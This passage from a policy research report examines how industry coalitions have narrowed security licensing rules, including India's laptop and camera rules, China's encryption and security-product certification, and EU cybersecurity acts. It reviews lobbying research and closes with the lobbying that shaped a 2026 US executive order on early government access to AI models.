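| Security products, China, 2009 | US and EU governments, trade groups | No certification for commercial sales | Certification for government purchases only | Police ministry runs a separate licence | Yes, from 2017 |
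| Cyber Resilience Act, EU, 2024 | Manufacturers, open-source groups | Fewer outside checks, protection for open source | Most of it | Cyber agencies receive reports of flaws | Commission can extend the lists |
| Cloud certificate, EU, 2024 | US cloud companies and their allies | No ownership test | A draft without the test, then years of delay | France's cyber agency runs a stricter national scheme | In part, through rules on risky suppliers |

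### India's laptop licence

On 3 August 2023 India's trade regulator announced that importers would immediately need a licence for seven kinds of computer equipment, including laptops and tablets. The government said it wanted "trusted hardware and systems". It also wanted to encourage local manufacturing and reduce the trade imbalance with China. The licence did not require a security test, so a company could not prepare for it by making its laptops more secure.

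The next day, the regulator postponed the requirement to 1 November (India Briefing, *Government May Reconsider Implementing India’s Import Restrictions on Laptops, Tablets, and PCs*, 2023). Companies had asked for more time. Later that month Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, raised the matter with India because the licence would affect American companies such as Dell and HP. In September officials told Reuters that the government would wait a year before deciding whether to require a licence at all (Vengattil and Acharya, 2023).

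In October 2023 the government introduced an "import management system" instead. The Economic Times' *Decision on import management system for laptops, tablets to be given post-September* (2024) reports that importers had to seek an authorisation, which let the government monitor shipments, and that the first authorisations were valid until September 2024. In WTO terms, India moved from a licence it could refuse towards automatic licensing. Companies continued to sell laptops, but the government still had a system it could tighten later.

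This is why the US government kept complaining. In its 2024 report on trade barriers, it called India's use of import restrictions "opaque and unpredictable", according to Outlook Business' *US Continues To Raise Concerns With India On Import Regime* (2024). The system was still in place in spring 2025, when India Seatrade News described it as less strict than licensing. The 2026 report still listed import licensing among India's trade barriers, according to The Economic Times' *USTR lists India’s UPI and data rules as trade barriers* (2026).

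India has since pursued the licence's industrial aims through government purchasing. In November 2026 the electronics ministry revised its "Made in India" rules for government computer hardware to reward local research, design and chip manufacturing as well as assembly, according to Hindustan Times' *Meity revises ‘Made in India’ rules for govt IT hardware purchases* (2026).

### India's camera tests

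Heise's *India has surveillance cameras extensively checked before sale* explains that for years India required security checks only for cameras that public authorities used. Rules that took effect on 9 April 2025 extended the checks to all internet-connected surveillance cameras. Makers must submit each model to a government laboratory and disclose its hardware, software and source code. They cannot sell the model without the laboratory's approval, so the rules are a full licensing gate.

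Six days before the deadline, officials met executives from 17 companies, including Bosch, Honeywell, Motorola, South Korea's Hanwha and China's Xiaomi. Many said they weren't ready and asked for a delay. The government refused because the policy "addresses a genuine security issue", according to official minutes quoted in a Reuters report in Malaya (2025).

The makers complained that India had too few laboratories, that factory inspections took too long and that officials wanted to examine sensitive source code. On the day the rules began, Hanwha's director for South Asia predicted in an e-mail to the ministry, quoted by SOFX, that the industry would lose millions of dollars. The shortage of laboratories is a better argument for delay than a general complaint about cost, because a company can't sell even a secure camera until a laboratory has tested it.

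It is unclear how strictly India applied the rules in the first year. According to the Reuters report, they cover models made or imported since April 2025. But compulsory certification began on 1 April 2026 according to Das Gupta's *Homegrown firms rush to fill network camera gap as Chinese players blocked* (September 2026), Krishnan's *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other* (2026) and Singh's *Intelligence Agencies Flag Security Risks In ‘Made In India’ CCTV Cameras*. The later date might mark the end of a transition for older models. If so, the makers got some of the extra time that officials had refused them at the meeting.

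The effect on Chinese companies is clearer. Das Gupta reports that they held about a third of the Indian market before the April 2026 deadline, and that certification has effectively blocked large ones such as Hikvision and Dahua from selling there. By August 2026 Indian firms had certificates for more than 196 models. Camera makers have started buying their main chips from Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Singapore instead of China. The tests may improve security, but they also protect Indian manufacturers, and the market figures don't separate the two effects.

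Enforcement has been patchy. Of about 770 internet camera listings checked on Amazon and Flipkart, more than 700 were for models missing from the public database of approved products, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon, Flipkart review CCTV camera listings on selling platforms in India* (2026). Both companies were reviewing the listings, which came from third-party sellers. Buyers looking for a cheap camera online may therefore see mostly unapproved products, while the manufacturers that applied for approval have paid for testing.

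A directorate of India's electronics ministry runs the tests, but intelligence agencies supply warnings. Singh reports that the agencies have flagged Indian-branded cameras that contain Chinese processors and software and connect to foreign cloud services. Such warnings could lead the ministry to ask for more evidence.

Several differences might explain why India retreated on laptops but not on cameras. It announced the laptop licence without warning, whereas trade publications had told camera makers about their deadline in advance. India depended heavily on imported laptops, but domestic firms could replace many of the Chinese cameras. The US government objected to the laptop licence, but it had already restricted Hikvision and Dahua at home. Indian officials could also point to specific fears about spying through cameras, and those fears grew. Krishnan describes allegations from March 2026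 that Pakistan's intelligence service had used Chinese-made cameras to spy in northern India. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

### Source code for phones and telecoms equipment

In January 2026 Reuters reported that India was considering making compulsory the smartphone security standards that officials had drafted in 2023. Phone makers would have to carry out a complete security assessment, and Indian laboratories could then check their claims by examining source code. The proposals would also require phones to keep activity logs for a year, according to Business Recorder's *India’s smartphone security proposal faces backlash over privacy concerns* (2026).

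MAIT, an Indian trade association for technology companies, told the government that source code review was "not possible" because of secrecy and privacy. The Star's *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul* (2026) adds that Apple refused a similar Chinese request between 2014 and 2016. According to Profit (2026), MAIT also argued that major countries elsewhere did not require such reviews and asked the ministry to drop the proposal. Privacy advocates objected too, mainly because they feared more surveillance.

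"Not possible" probably means "not acceptable", since India already demands source code from camera makers and some of them have obtained certificates. But a phone's operating system is far larger than a camera's software and worth much more to its owner, and a leak could help attackers find flaws in hundreds of millions of phones. A laboratory might reduce that risk by reading the code on the maker's premises instead of keeping a copy. Without the code, though, testers may miss a hidden function that activates under rare conditions.

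The dispute may have been partly about an old text. According to an article carried by LexisNexis (2026), MAIT later pointed out that the telecoms department's National Centre for Communication Security had removed the language on source code disclosure in June 2025. The phone standards originated at the centre, which writes security requirements for telecoms equipment. But MAIT's confidential protest argued against source code review months after the removal, which is hard to reconcile with its later statement. One possible explanation is that the electronics ministry, which had recently taken over responsibility for phones, reopened the 2023 version.

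In the same article, an official says that the ministry was working with companies to find out which standards were practical, and that phones were exempt from certification in the meantime. The ministry described the talks as routine consultation. As of January 2026, the manufacturers had therefore kept phones exempt, but they had no lasting promise that source code review was ruled out. The exemption did not cover other telecoms equipment, although the June 2025 deletion had removed the most contentious demand from the text.

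### China's encryption rules

American companies won the right to export strong encryption in January 2000, just as China was trying to keep it out. A Chinese regulation that became public in November 1999 banned the sale of imported encryption software and required anyone using encryption to get permission. Ordinary e-mail programs, browsers and mobile phones contain encryption. If China had enforced the ban, Microsoft could not have launched Windows 2000 there in March.

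The regulation also gave companies until 31 January to register the encryption they used, and few did. Some Western firms said they would rather close their Chinese operations than hand over secret information. The Christian Science Monitor's *Business lobby gets China to soften software law* describes business groups meeting officials almost every week. *China Reverses Harsh Internet Rules, Easing Threat to Trade* (Forney, 2000) reports that the State Encryption Management Commission, the body behind the regulation, worked with China's spy service.

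In March 2000 the commission issued a circular limiting the rules to specialised products whose main purpose is encryption. The circular excluded mobile phones, Windows and browsers by name. The commission also promised that China would not make companies deposit their encryption keys with a third party, a policy the Clinton administration had recently failed to win support for in the United States.

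The evidence of lobbying is unusually direct here, because the circular itself mentions foreign businesses' attention to the rules. It also refers to China's effort to join the WTO, which gave the government its own reason to compromise. The original rule was also barely workable, since other ministries seem not to have known about it and a strict ban would have disrupted Chinese banks and phone networks as well as foreign companies. Lobbying may have sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

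The exemption did little for companies that specialised in encryption. In *China's Transitional Review Mechanism* (2009), a European Communities submission to the WTO, European officials complained that only approved Chinese companies could make or distribute encryption products. Even a foreign-owned company based in China could not get a licence. Chinese government bodies and state-owned enterprises had to buy certified products, which closed more of the market to foreign companies.

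For everyone else, the "core function" limit of 2000 lasted about two decades. In March 2020 DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology trade association, asked China to preserve it because almost all digital products contain some encryption. Commenting on a proposed revision of the regulation, the association warned that the new text would cover nearly all the encryption that businesses and consumers used. The revised regulation took effect in July 2023 and exempts encryption in mass-market consumer products from import licensing. This exemption preserves part of what companies won in 2000, but it is less useful to companies that sell business equipment.

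### China's certification of security products

In August 2007 China notified the WTO of 13 draft regulations, each for a different type of information-security product, such as firewalls, secure routers, operating systems, backup tools and anti-spam software. The regulations would have required a certificate to sell these products in China. To get one, a manufacturer would have had to let inspectors into its factory, send the product to an approved laboratory and meet Chinese security standards. Pinsent Masons' *China drops controversial ‘trade barrier’ for IT products* estimates that this could take 100 days or more. The certification agency set a deadline of 1 May 2009.

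The main objectors were the American and European governments and the trade association EICTA, whose members included Cisco, Microsoft and Intel. In *Transitional Review Mechanism Pursuant to Section 18 of the Protocol* (2008), American officials asked China not to adopt any compulsory security certification for commercial products. They argued that other countries tested only products for sensitive government and national-security uses. Companies also worried that technical details they gave Chinese laboratories would reach competitors.

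China's certification agency at first defended the plan. According to a US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks (2008), Liu Weijun, a senior official there, told US officials in May 2008 that information security served China's economic, social and political interests. He also argued that the scheme followed WTO rules and resembled China's existing safety mark, which already covered some computer equipment.

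China retreated in two stages. In September 2008 Vice Premier Wang Qishan promised to delay the final regulations while Chinese and foreign experts discussed them. On 29 April 2009, two days before the deadline, China dropped the requirement for commercial sales and postponed it for government purchases until May 2010. The US trade office welcomed the change but still objected to the rules for government purchases (USTR 2009).

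The scope was still uncertain. In an October 2009 submission, the Europeans complained that the rules might cover state-owned companies in energy, telecoms, banking and insurance. A firewall maker could now sell to a private hotel in Shanghai without the new certificate and would need one to sell to a ministry, but it could not be sure whether it needed one to sell to a state-owned bank. The police ministry ran a separate security scheme, and the Europeans asked how it related to the certificates.

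In 2009, a Pinsent Masons lawyer saw no sign that the retreat was only temporary, but in 2017 China's Cybersecurity Law began requiring listed security products to be certified or tested before sale. The first list, published that year, included firewalls, as the 2007 drafts had. The 2023 list contains 38 types of product, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

On 1 July 2023 China repealed the certification for government purchases, the part that had survived the 2009 compromise, and stopped issuing a separate sales licence that the police ministry had required for some security products. The newer list-based system replaced both. Baker McKenzie (2023) described this as an effort to simplify overlapping schemes and expected the list to grow to cover products that had needed the police licence. The maker of a listed firewall now needs approval to sell to a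 hotel as well as to a government ministry, though it may deal with fewer authorities than before.

The foreign objectors had relied heavily on the argument that no other country did this. The argument worked in 2009, but it depended on other countries not changing their practice. The EU, which had opposed the Chinese scheme, has since decided that an outside body must assess every commercial firewall sold in Europe.

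### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and the EU adopted it two years later. It covers most products that contain software or connect to a network, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

How much outside scrutiny a product gets depends on its class. The maker of a word processor can assess the product itself and declare that it complies. Makers of browsers and password managers, which are class I "important" products, can do the same only if they fully follow recognised European standards or hold a suitable certificate. Class II products, such as firewalls, always need an outside assessment. The strictest class is a short list of "critical" products, such as smartcards, for which the Commission can require a European security certificate.

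Class II is therefore a licensing gate, and class I becomes one if a maker doesn't use the standards. If a standard for browsers isn't ready in time, for example, browser makers may have to wait for outside assessments that the law was meant to let them avoid.

| | 2022 proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | 23 types of product | 19 types |
| Class II | 15 types, including desktop and mobile operating systems | 4 types: firewalls and similar tools, software for running virtual machines, and two kinds of tamper-resistant chip |
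| Top class | No products named | 3 types |
| Time before the main duties apply | 24 months | 36 months |
| Open-source software | Exempt outside commercial activity | Same principle with clearer limits, and light duties for supporting organisations |

In November 2023, manufacturers including Siemens and Ericsson warned that the proposal could disrupt supply chains. They asked for a shorter list of high-risk products and more freedom to assess their own products, and got much of what they wanted. Microsoft, Apple and Google benefited from the move of operating systems to class I, where they can avoid an outside assessment by following the standards.

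But the lists also grew in places. The proposal put industrial firewalls in class II and other firewalls in class I, while the final law puts them all in class II. Legislators also added consumer products to class I, including smart locks, baby monitors and some internet-connected toys. These additions make it unlikely that industry simply wrote the final lists. The Commission can also add new types of product later, so manufacturers could lose some of their gains without another full legislative process.

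Open-source software caused a separate dispute. Programmers, often unpaid, publish its code for anyone to use and change, and commercial products rely heavily on it. The proposal exempted such software unless someone supplied it in the course of a commercial activity, but suggested that charging for technical support could count as commercial. Groups including the Eclipse Foundation and the Python Software Foundation objected that a non-profit might become legally responsible for code it gave away.

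Suppose volunteers maintain a free program that compresses files, a foundation hosts it, and a company puts it in a camera. Under the final law, the volunteers have no duties for contributing code. The foundation may count as an "open-source software steward", which must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some serious flaws, but faces no fines. The company is responsible for the whole camera, including the free program. The law therefore exempts the people least able to pay for compliance, while someone is still responsible for the product on sale. It helps people less if they download the program directly, because no manufacturer has checked it.

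Security agencies receive sensitive information, but they don't decide whether a product may go on sale. Since September 2026, makers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Security researchers had warned in 2023 that a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would attract hackers and might tempt intelligence agencies. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline, though the final law lets national response teams delay sharing a report in some circumstances.

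### Who may run a secure cloud

The EU dispute over cloud services was about who controls the provider as well as how well it protects data. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, drafts certification schemes, which are voluntary unless another law makes them compulsory. France wanted the highest cloud certificate to exclude companies subject to foreign law, as the scheme run by its own national cybersecurity agency does.

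Supporters of this "sovereignty" requirement pointed out that an American court can order an American company to hand over data stored in Europe, and that better encryption or locks don't help if the company holds the keys. Opponents, including trade associations for American cloud companies, replied that the requirement would exclude some of the most capable providers because of their nationality, and that customers might end up with a European service that was legally safer but easier to hack.

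An early draft of the EU's cybersecurity labeling scheme would have made non-European providers set up a joint venture with a European company. By 2024 a new draft instead required them only to disclose information such as where they store data, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme*. Eighteen European companies, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, asked governments to restore the stricter version. Some of them sold cloud services that would have faced less competition under it, though Airbus could also argue for it as a customer with sensitive data.

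The American companies had won the change, but they could not get certified under the scheme because the EU never adopted it. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reports that the EU had formally adopted only one EU-wide scheme since 2019, for products under the Common Criteria. France could keep its stricter national scheme while the European one stalled.

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a new version of the Cybersecurity Act. It would base certification on technical criteria and exclude sovereignty requirements as far as possible, according to Clifford Chance (2026). TechInformed reports that ENISA would have one year from the Commission's request to draft a scheme, and that the Commission expected work on the cloud scheme to resume.

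The same proposal reintroduced questions of foreign control elsewhere. Under the process described in *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026), the EU would assess risks in a critical supply chain, and the Commission could then designate a country as a cybersecurity concern. The Commission would identify suppliers under that country's control and could put them on a high-risk list. Listed suppliers could not get European certificates, even if their products passed every technical test. Telecoms operators would have to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of mobile networks within 36 months.

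This would probably affect Huawei much more than Amazon. The old cloud requirement excluded companies from every country outside the EU, including allies, whereas the new one would start with a finding about a particular country. Charalambous and Michael question whether a uniform European approach is needed. By most accounts, fewer than half the member states had acted on the EU's voluntary 2020 advice about risky telecoms suppliers, and some of the others may have judged the risk differently.

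China opposed the plan from the start. It argued that the plan broke WTO rules and intruded on member states' responsibility for national security, according to Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, citing Politico, reports that in late November 2026 member states dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the decision.

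Regulators could still restrict individual suppliers, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026) notes that Huawei remains exposed. But the Commission would have to make a case against each company instead of starting from a finding about China as a whole. That would take more evidence and give each company more to contest.

The member states' retreat is a negotiating position, and the Parliament also has a say in the final law. The cloud dispute could also reopen. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said ministers discussing a separate Cloud and AI Development Act agreed that Europe must reduce its dependence on others. She also wanted to keep the single market open, an aim that already conflicted with reducing dependence when France first asked for a sovereignty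 requirement.

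## When do industry coalitions win changes to rules?

Governments loosened their rules on encryption and laptops after companies objected. But such cases can mislead, because people write more about rules that changed than about rules that didn't. Political scientists have tried to avoid this bias by studying large samples of policy disputes. They find that most attempts to change US federal policy fail, and that money predicts the winners poorly. Businesses seem to do better at getting agencies to adjust the details of regulations, especially when nobody argues the other side.

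### How often do lobbying campaigns succeed?

The broadest sample comes from Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They picked organisations from federal lobbying records, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

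Policy hadn't changed on almost seven issues in ten after two years, and still hadn't on six in ten after four. The side with more resources won only 45 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers measured resources, partly because well-funded campaigns tend to attract well-funded opponents. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Policy changed on five of the 12 where the side seeking change had the advantage, while the defenders of existing policy won six of the seven where they had it.

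The researchers also estimated each side's chance of success within two years, holding other factors constant.

| | Defending existing policy | Seeking a change |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer resources than most sides, relative to opponents (20th percentile) | 76% | 17% |
| More resources than most sides, relative to opponents (80th percentile) | 94% | 32% |
| President's administration is not on the other side | 88% | 24% |
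| President's administration is on the other side | 29% | 6% |

The administration's position mattered much more than resources did, although these estimates rest on few cases. The administration actively sought change on 12 of the issues and defended existing policy on 18.

Narrowing a licensing gate already in force should be harder for a coalition than stopping a proposed one, because the government has to change existing policy. The export-control cases fit this pattern. The government dropped the 2015 proposal on intrusion software much faster than it loosened the encryption rules, though the agencies also cared more about encryption.

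Money could still matter despite these results, because existing policy partly reflects earlier fights, which wealthy groups may have won. The sample came from lobbyists who mostly deal with Congress, so it probably undercounts technical disputes inside agencies, which settle many of a gate's details.

### Do agencies listen more to business?

An American agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites written comments and then issues a final rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

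*The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee 2019) reviews studies in which other scholars found few major changes between draft and final rules, which suggests that comments may not matter much. But lobbying may already have worked by the time the draft appears. In research on 36 Department of Transportation rules, Yackee and her colleagues found signs that early commenters shaped the drafts and sometimes blocked proposals they didn't want. Lobbyists and officials often talk privately at this stage, and a study that starts with the published draft will miss those conversations.

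Lobbying can also continue after the comment period. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews significant rules from most agencies before they become final. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) analysed more than 1,500 rules that it reviewed. Rules changed more when groups lobbied. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did. Haeder and Yackee later found that the content of rules lobbied at this stage changed by 18 per cent on average. This figure measures how much officials rewrote, and some of the rewriting could have made rules stricter.

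Businesses took part in the Transportation Department rules more than others did and seemed to influence some outcomes, but they didn't dominate. Yackee suggests this was partly because state and local officials gave the department other information. In a separate study of 40 rules, she found that agencies responded less to interest groups when Congress had given clear instructions. A coalition therefore has less to gain from lobbying an agency about a gate's trigger if Congress writes that trigger into the statute.

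### Do companies do better together?

Early studies found that groups lobbying in coalitions did no better than other groups, or did worse (Dodyk, 2024, *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*). This may be because groups form coalitions on the issues that are hardest to win. Drawing on the Transportation research, Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influenced rules when their members agreed on a position and some could supply technical information.

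*The contextual nature of lobbying* (Klüver, 2011) used text analysis of submissions to the European Commission to study 2,696 interest groups on 56 issues. A group's success depended on the size of its side relative to the others and on how much attention the issue received. The group's own characteristics had no systematic effect. Klüver counts all groups that want the same outcome as a coalition, whether or not they work together, so her result doesn't show that a formal alliance helps groups succeed.

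Who joins a coalition may also matter. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that organisations had signed jointly on nearly 350 American rules. Agencies favoured requests from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not from coalitions dominated by business. This can be consistent with Yackee and Yackee, because a company may have more influence than a charity when each writes alone, yet gain little by adding other companies' signatures.

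In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 50 issues in five European countries and found that diverse coalitions did better on prominent issues, while coalitions of similar groups did better on obscure ones. This may be because officials want to point to broad support when they make a controversial decision. On an obscure issue, few people notice how broad a coalition is, and a diverse one still has to spend time agreeing on a compromise.

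Baumgartner and colleagues describe two coalitions of companies and advocacy groups. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually opposed each other, jointly persuaded Congress to spend more on medicines for patients without adequate insurance. Telephone companies recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to campaign to abolish a 3 per cent telephone tax, but Congress kept it during the period studied. Although the companies paid for the whole campaign, their allies had their own reasons to join, since many of their members had high phone bills.

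### How coalitions change officials' minds

Companies often know things that officials don't, such as how many products a rule would cover. Google, for example, estimated how many licences it would need under the intrusion-software proposal. Yackee cites evidence that officials pay more attention to technical arguments than to moral or personal ones, and that fewer kinds of group take part as a rule becomes more complex. On complex rules, officials may therefore hear a lot of detail from only one side.

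Officials may also hear only the favourable part of the evidence. Dodyk models two groups that can each pay for a study of a proposal's quality. If the groups compete, each has a reason to publish good results. In a coalition, they can hide a bad study, and the official can't tell whether they hid a study or never ran one.

For example, suppose a quarter of proposed exemptions are safe, and a study comes out favourable for 72 per cent of safe exemptions and 16 per cent of unsafe ones. The coalition runs one study and, if the result is unfavourable, hides it and runs a second. It shows the official only a favourable result. An official who knows about this practice and sees one favourable study should put the chance that the exemption is safe at 51 per cent. But in a third of these cases the coalition has hidden an unfavourable study, and an official who saw both would put the chance at 33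 per cent. If the official approves anything above 50 per cent, the coalition wins exemptions that the official would have rejected after seeing both studies.

In Dodyk's model, officials learn more from coalitions when they have a good alternative, because the groups then need two favourable studies to succeed and so combine their evidence. This is a theoretical result, and Dodyk hasn't measured how often real coalitions hide evidence. A regulator could reduce the risk of hidden evidence by requiring companies to register safety studies before they run them.

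Offering replacement text helps because officials who accept a complaint still have to write a workable rule. The critics of the intrusion-software controls, for example, helped write the exemptions that officials adopted. The studies above don't separate the effect of a good draft from the effect of the technical information that usually comes with it.

Unity matters partly because a split industry gives officials an excuse to keep their own version. SMACNA, an American association of sheet-metal and air-conditioning contractors, recommends coalitions in *About Coalition Lobbying* because they send policymakers a uniform message. Coalitions can also recruit legislators to their side. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* finds that coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress, who disproportionately side with business-led coalitions. Legislators may prefer to join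 campaigns that are already likely to win, though, which would make their support look more effective than it is.

A company's threat to leave a market works if the government needs the product more than the company needs the sales. Some Western firms threatened to leave China over its 1999 encryption rules, and China had reason to take them seriously because it depended on foreign software. India had less reason to fear losing foreign camera makers because domestic firms could partly replace them. A government that wants to build up its own industry may even be glad to see foreign companies leave.

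Foreign governments can offer or withhold things that companies can't, such as trade concessions. American officials pressed India about laptops and China about security certification, and both governments retreated at least for a time. This help has limits in security disputes, because a complaint from a foreign state is unlikely to reassure officials who already suspect that state will use the product for spying.

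Companies can also sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives their comments more force because American courts may overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. *Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, covers 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. As The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* recounts, the regulated firms submitted most of the detailed comments that the agency had to answer to satisfy the courts. They also dominated its informal meetings. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave companies more room to dispute agencies' readings of unclear statutes by ending judges' practice of deferring to reasonable ones.

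Litigation is less useful against export controls because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, as Bernstein did over his encryption program, or argue that officials exceeded their authority under the statute.

The evidence is weakest for campaign money. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, researchers have found no systematic link between contributions and policy success. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, so a favourable vote after a donation is little evidence that the money changed it. Donations may still help donors get meetings. Hiring former officials was slightly positively associated with success on some measures, and businesses employed more than three times as many of them as citizens'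 groups did.

### Four theories of business influence

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. An industry with enough political power will try to keep out new competitors, and licensing is an obvious way to do so. His evidence included American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, which were tighter where trucks competed more closely with railways and looser where farmers owned many trucks. If Stigler is right, large companies may support a gate and then seek changes that help them more than newcomers. He treated regulation that burdens an industry as the exception, so his theory is less helpful for explaining rules that large companies spend years fighting.

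Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines how public attention affected the rules for corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. He found that managers generally got the rules they wanted while voters ignored the subject. Politicians and journalists deferred to the managers' expertise. Once the public began to care, politicians could win votes by opposing the managers, and lobbying lost much of its power.

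Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) examines the US Chamber of Commerce and, according to Baumgartner and colleagues, concludes that the Chamber was largely unable to get what it wanted. The Chamber's members are so varied that it can take a strong position only on questions that affect nearly all businesses, such as labour law or health costs. Those questions also mobilise unions, consumer groups and environmentalists, and they divide the political parties.

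Smith's finding is about business as a whole, so it doesn't necessarily mean that unity harms a coalition within a single industry. Culpepper would expect the companies in one industry to win when they agree completely about a technical rule that nobody else has heard of.

A regulator might resist even then. Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA gained much of its independence from its reputation for protecting patients. If a drug it approved kills people, journalists can find the victims and ask who approved it. Patients who die while waiting for a good drug are harder to identify. The agency therefore has a strong reason to refuse a change that could lead to a visible disaster, even if companies want it.

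Concern for its reputation can also lead a regulator to move faster. In an earlier study (2002), Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs sooner when the disease had a wealthy patient organisation or received more media coverage. This is one of the few statistical studies of outside pressure on a licensing gate, but the pressure came from patients as well as industry. Agencies can also use their power over rulemaking procedure to insulate themselves from pressure, as Potter describes in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*.

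### Why success is hard to measure

Comparing a draft rule with the final version can overstate or understate companies' influence. Suppose an agency plans a 60-day review but proposes 90 days because it expects companies to ask for less, then cuts the period to 60 after they complain. A researcher comparing the texts would count this as a win for the companies, although they got only what the agency had planned. If the agency had instead wanted 90 days but proposed 60 to avoid a fight, the researcher would miss the companies' influence.

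Companies also choose which rules to lobby on. If they mostly lobby when they expect to win, those that lobby will tend to succeed even if lobbying has no effect. Yackee notes that most research on rulemaking is observational, which makes it hard to establish cause. Internal drafts and meeting records would help, but outsiders rarely see them.

Most of the studies cover ordinary rules rather than security licensing. Agencies that write rules on truck safety or toxic chemicals usually publish a draft and keep a file of comments. A security agency may instead work from classified evidence or send a private letter to one company. That leaves less information for a coalition to use in its arguments and for researchers to study.

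### Expectations for licensing gates

The evidence and theories suggest seven expectations about narrowing, each of which future cases could contradict.

| Condition | Effect on narrowing | Reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected firms want the same change | More likely | Officials don't have to choose between them | Divided industries win as often |
| Few outsiders are paying attention | More likely | Officials rely on companies' expertise and risk little anger | Coalitions win as often on front-page issues |
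| Someone has drafted a narrower text that keeps the gate's main purpose | More likely | Officials can give way without abandoning their aim | Coalitions that only complain do as well |
| The gate is still a proposal | More likely | Blocking a change is easier than making one | Existing gates shrink as easily |
| The president's administration wants the gate as it is | Less likely | It can resist pressure on its agencies and oppose bills in Congress | Coalitions win as often against the White House |
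| A visible accident has recently happened | Less likely | Regulators and politicians fear blame for the next one | Gates shrink as often after accidents |
| Large firms gain from the gate | Less likely | They have less reason to oppose it and may defend it | Firms protected by a gate still campaign to shrink it |

The last two may each apply to only part of a gate, so researchers would have to score each part separately. An accident may protect only the part that failed, as the FAA's continued expansion of delegation after the 737 MAX crashes suggests. A large firm might want a demanding gate for newcomers and a quick review of its own updates, so it could defend the trigger while lobbying to narrow the rules on later changes.

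Researchers would also have to include failed campaigns, because unity among firms predicts success only if it is more common in campaigns that succeed than in those that fail. If firms were united in nine out of ten campaigns that narrowed a gate, but also in nine out of ten that failed, knowing that firms were united would not help predict whether they would win.

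## What have AI companies and their allies narrowed so far?

AI companies and their allies have helped narrow several AI rules, mostly while officials were still drafting them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order offering the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in a May draft. California and New York dropped bans on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. But the industry has repeatedly failed to get Congress to override state AI laws, and in November 2026 the main House bill moved further from what AI companies wanted.

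The best evidence that a company caused a change is a lawmaker's statement crediting the company's request, such as one a California senator made in 2024. For the executive order, most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials and lobbyists, who may exaggerate or play down their own side's role.

### How 90 days became 30

In early May 2026, weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the administration was considering a government review of new models. Officials had already told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of their plans, according to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said companies might release future models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*,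 2026).

That would have been a full licensing gate. The remark alarmed the industry, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted on social media to calm it, according to Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*, which cites Politico. Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reports that by 8 May the administration had a draft that didn't require government approval.

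Officials had also considered an order requiring developers to give the government early access. Citing unnamed sources, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. Nobody has published that earlier draft, so it is hard to know how close it came to adoption.

| | Earlier draft, as sources described it | Leaked May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
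|---|---|---|---|
| Early government access | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Length of access | Not reported | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Clause ruling out a licensing requirement | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides which models count | Not reported | NSA director | NSA director |

Trump was due to sign the voluntary version on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

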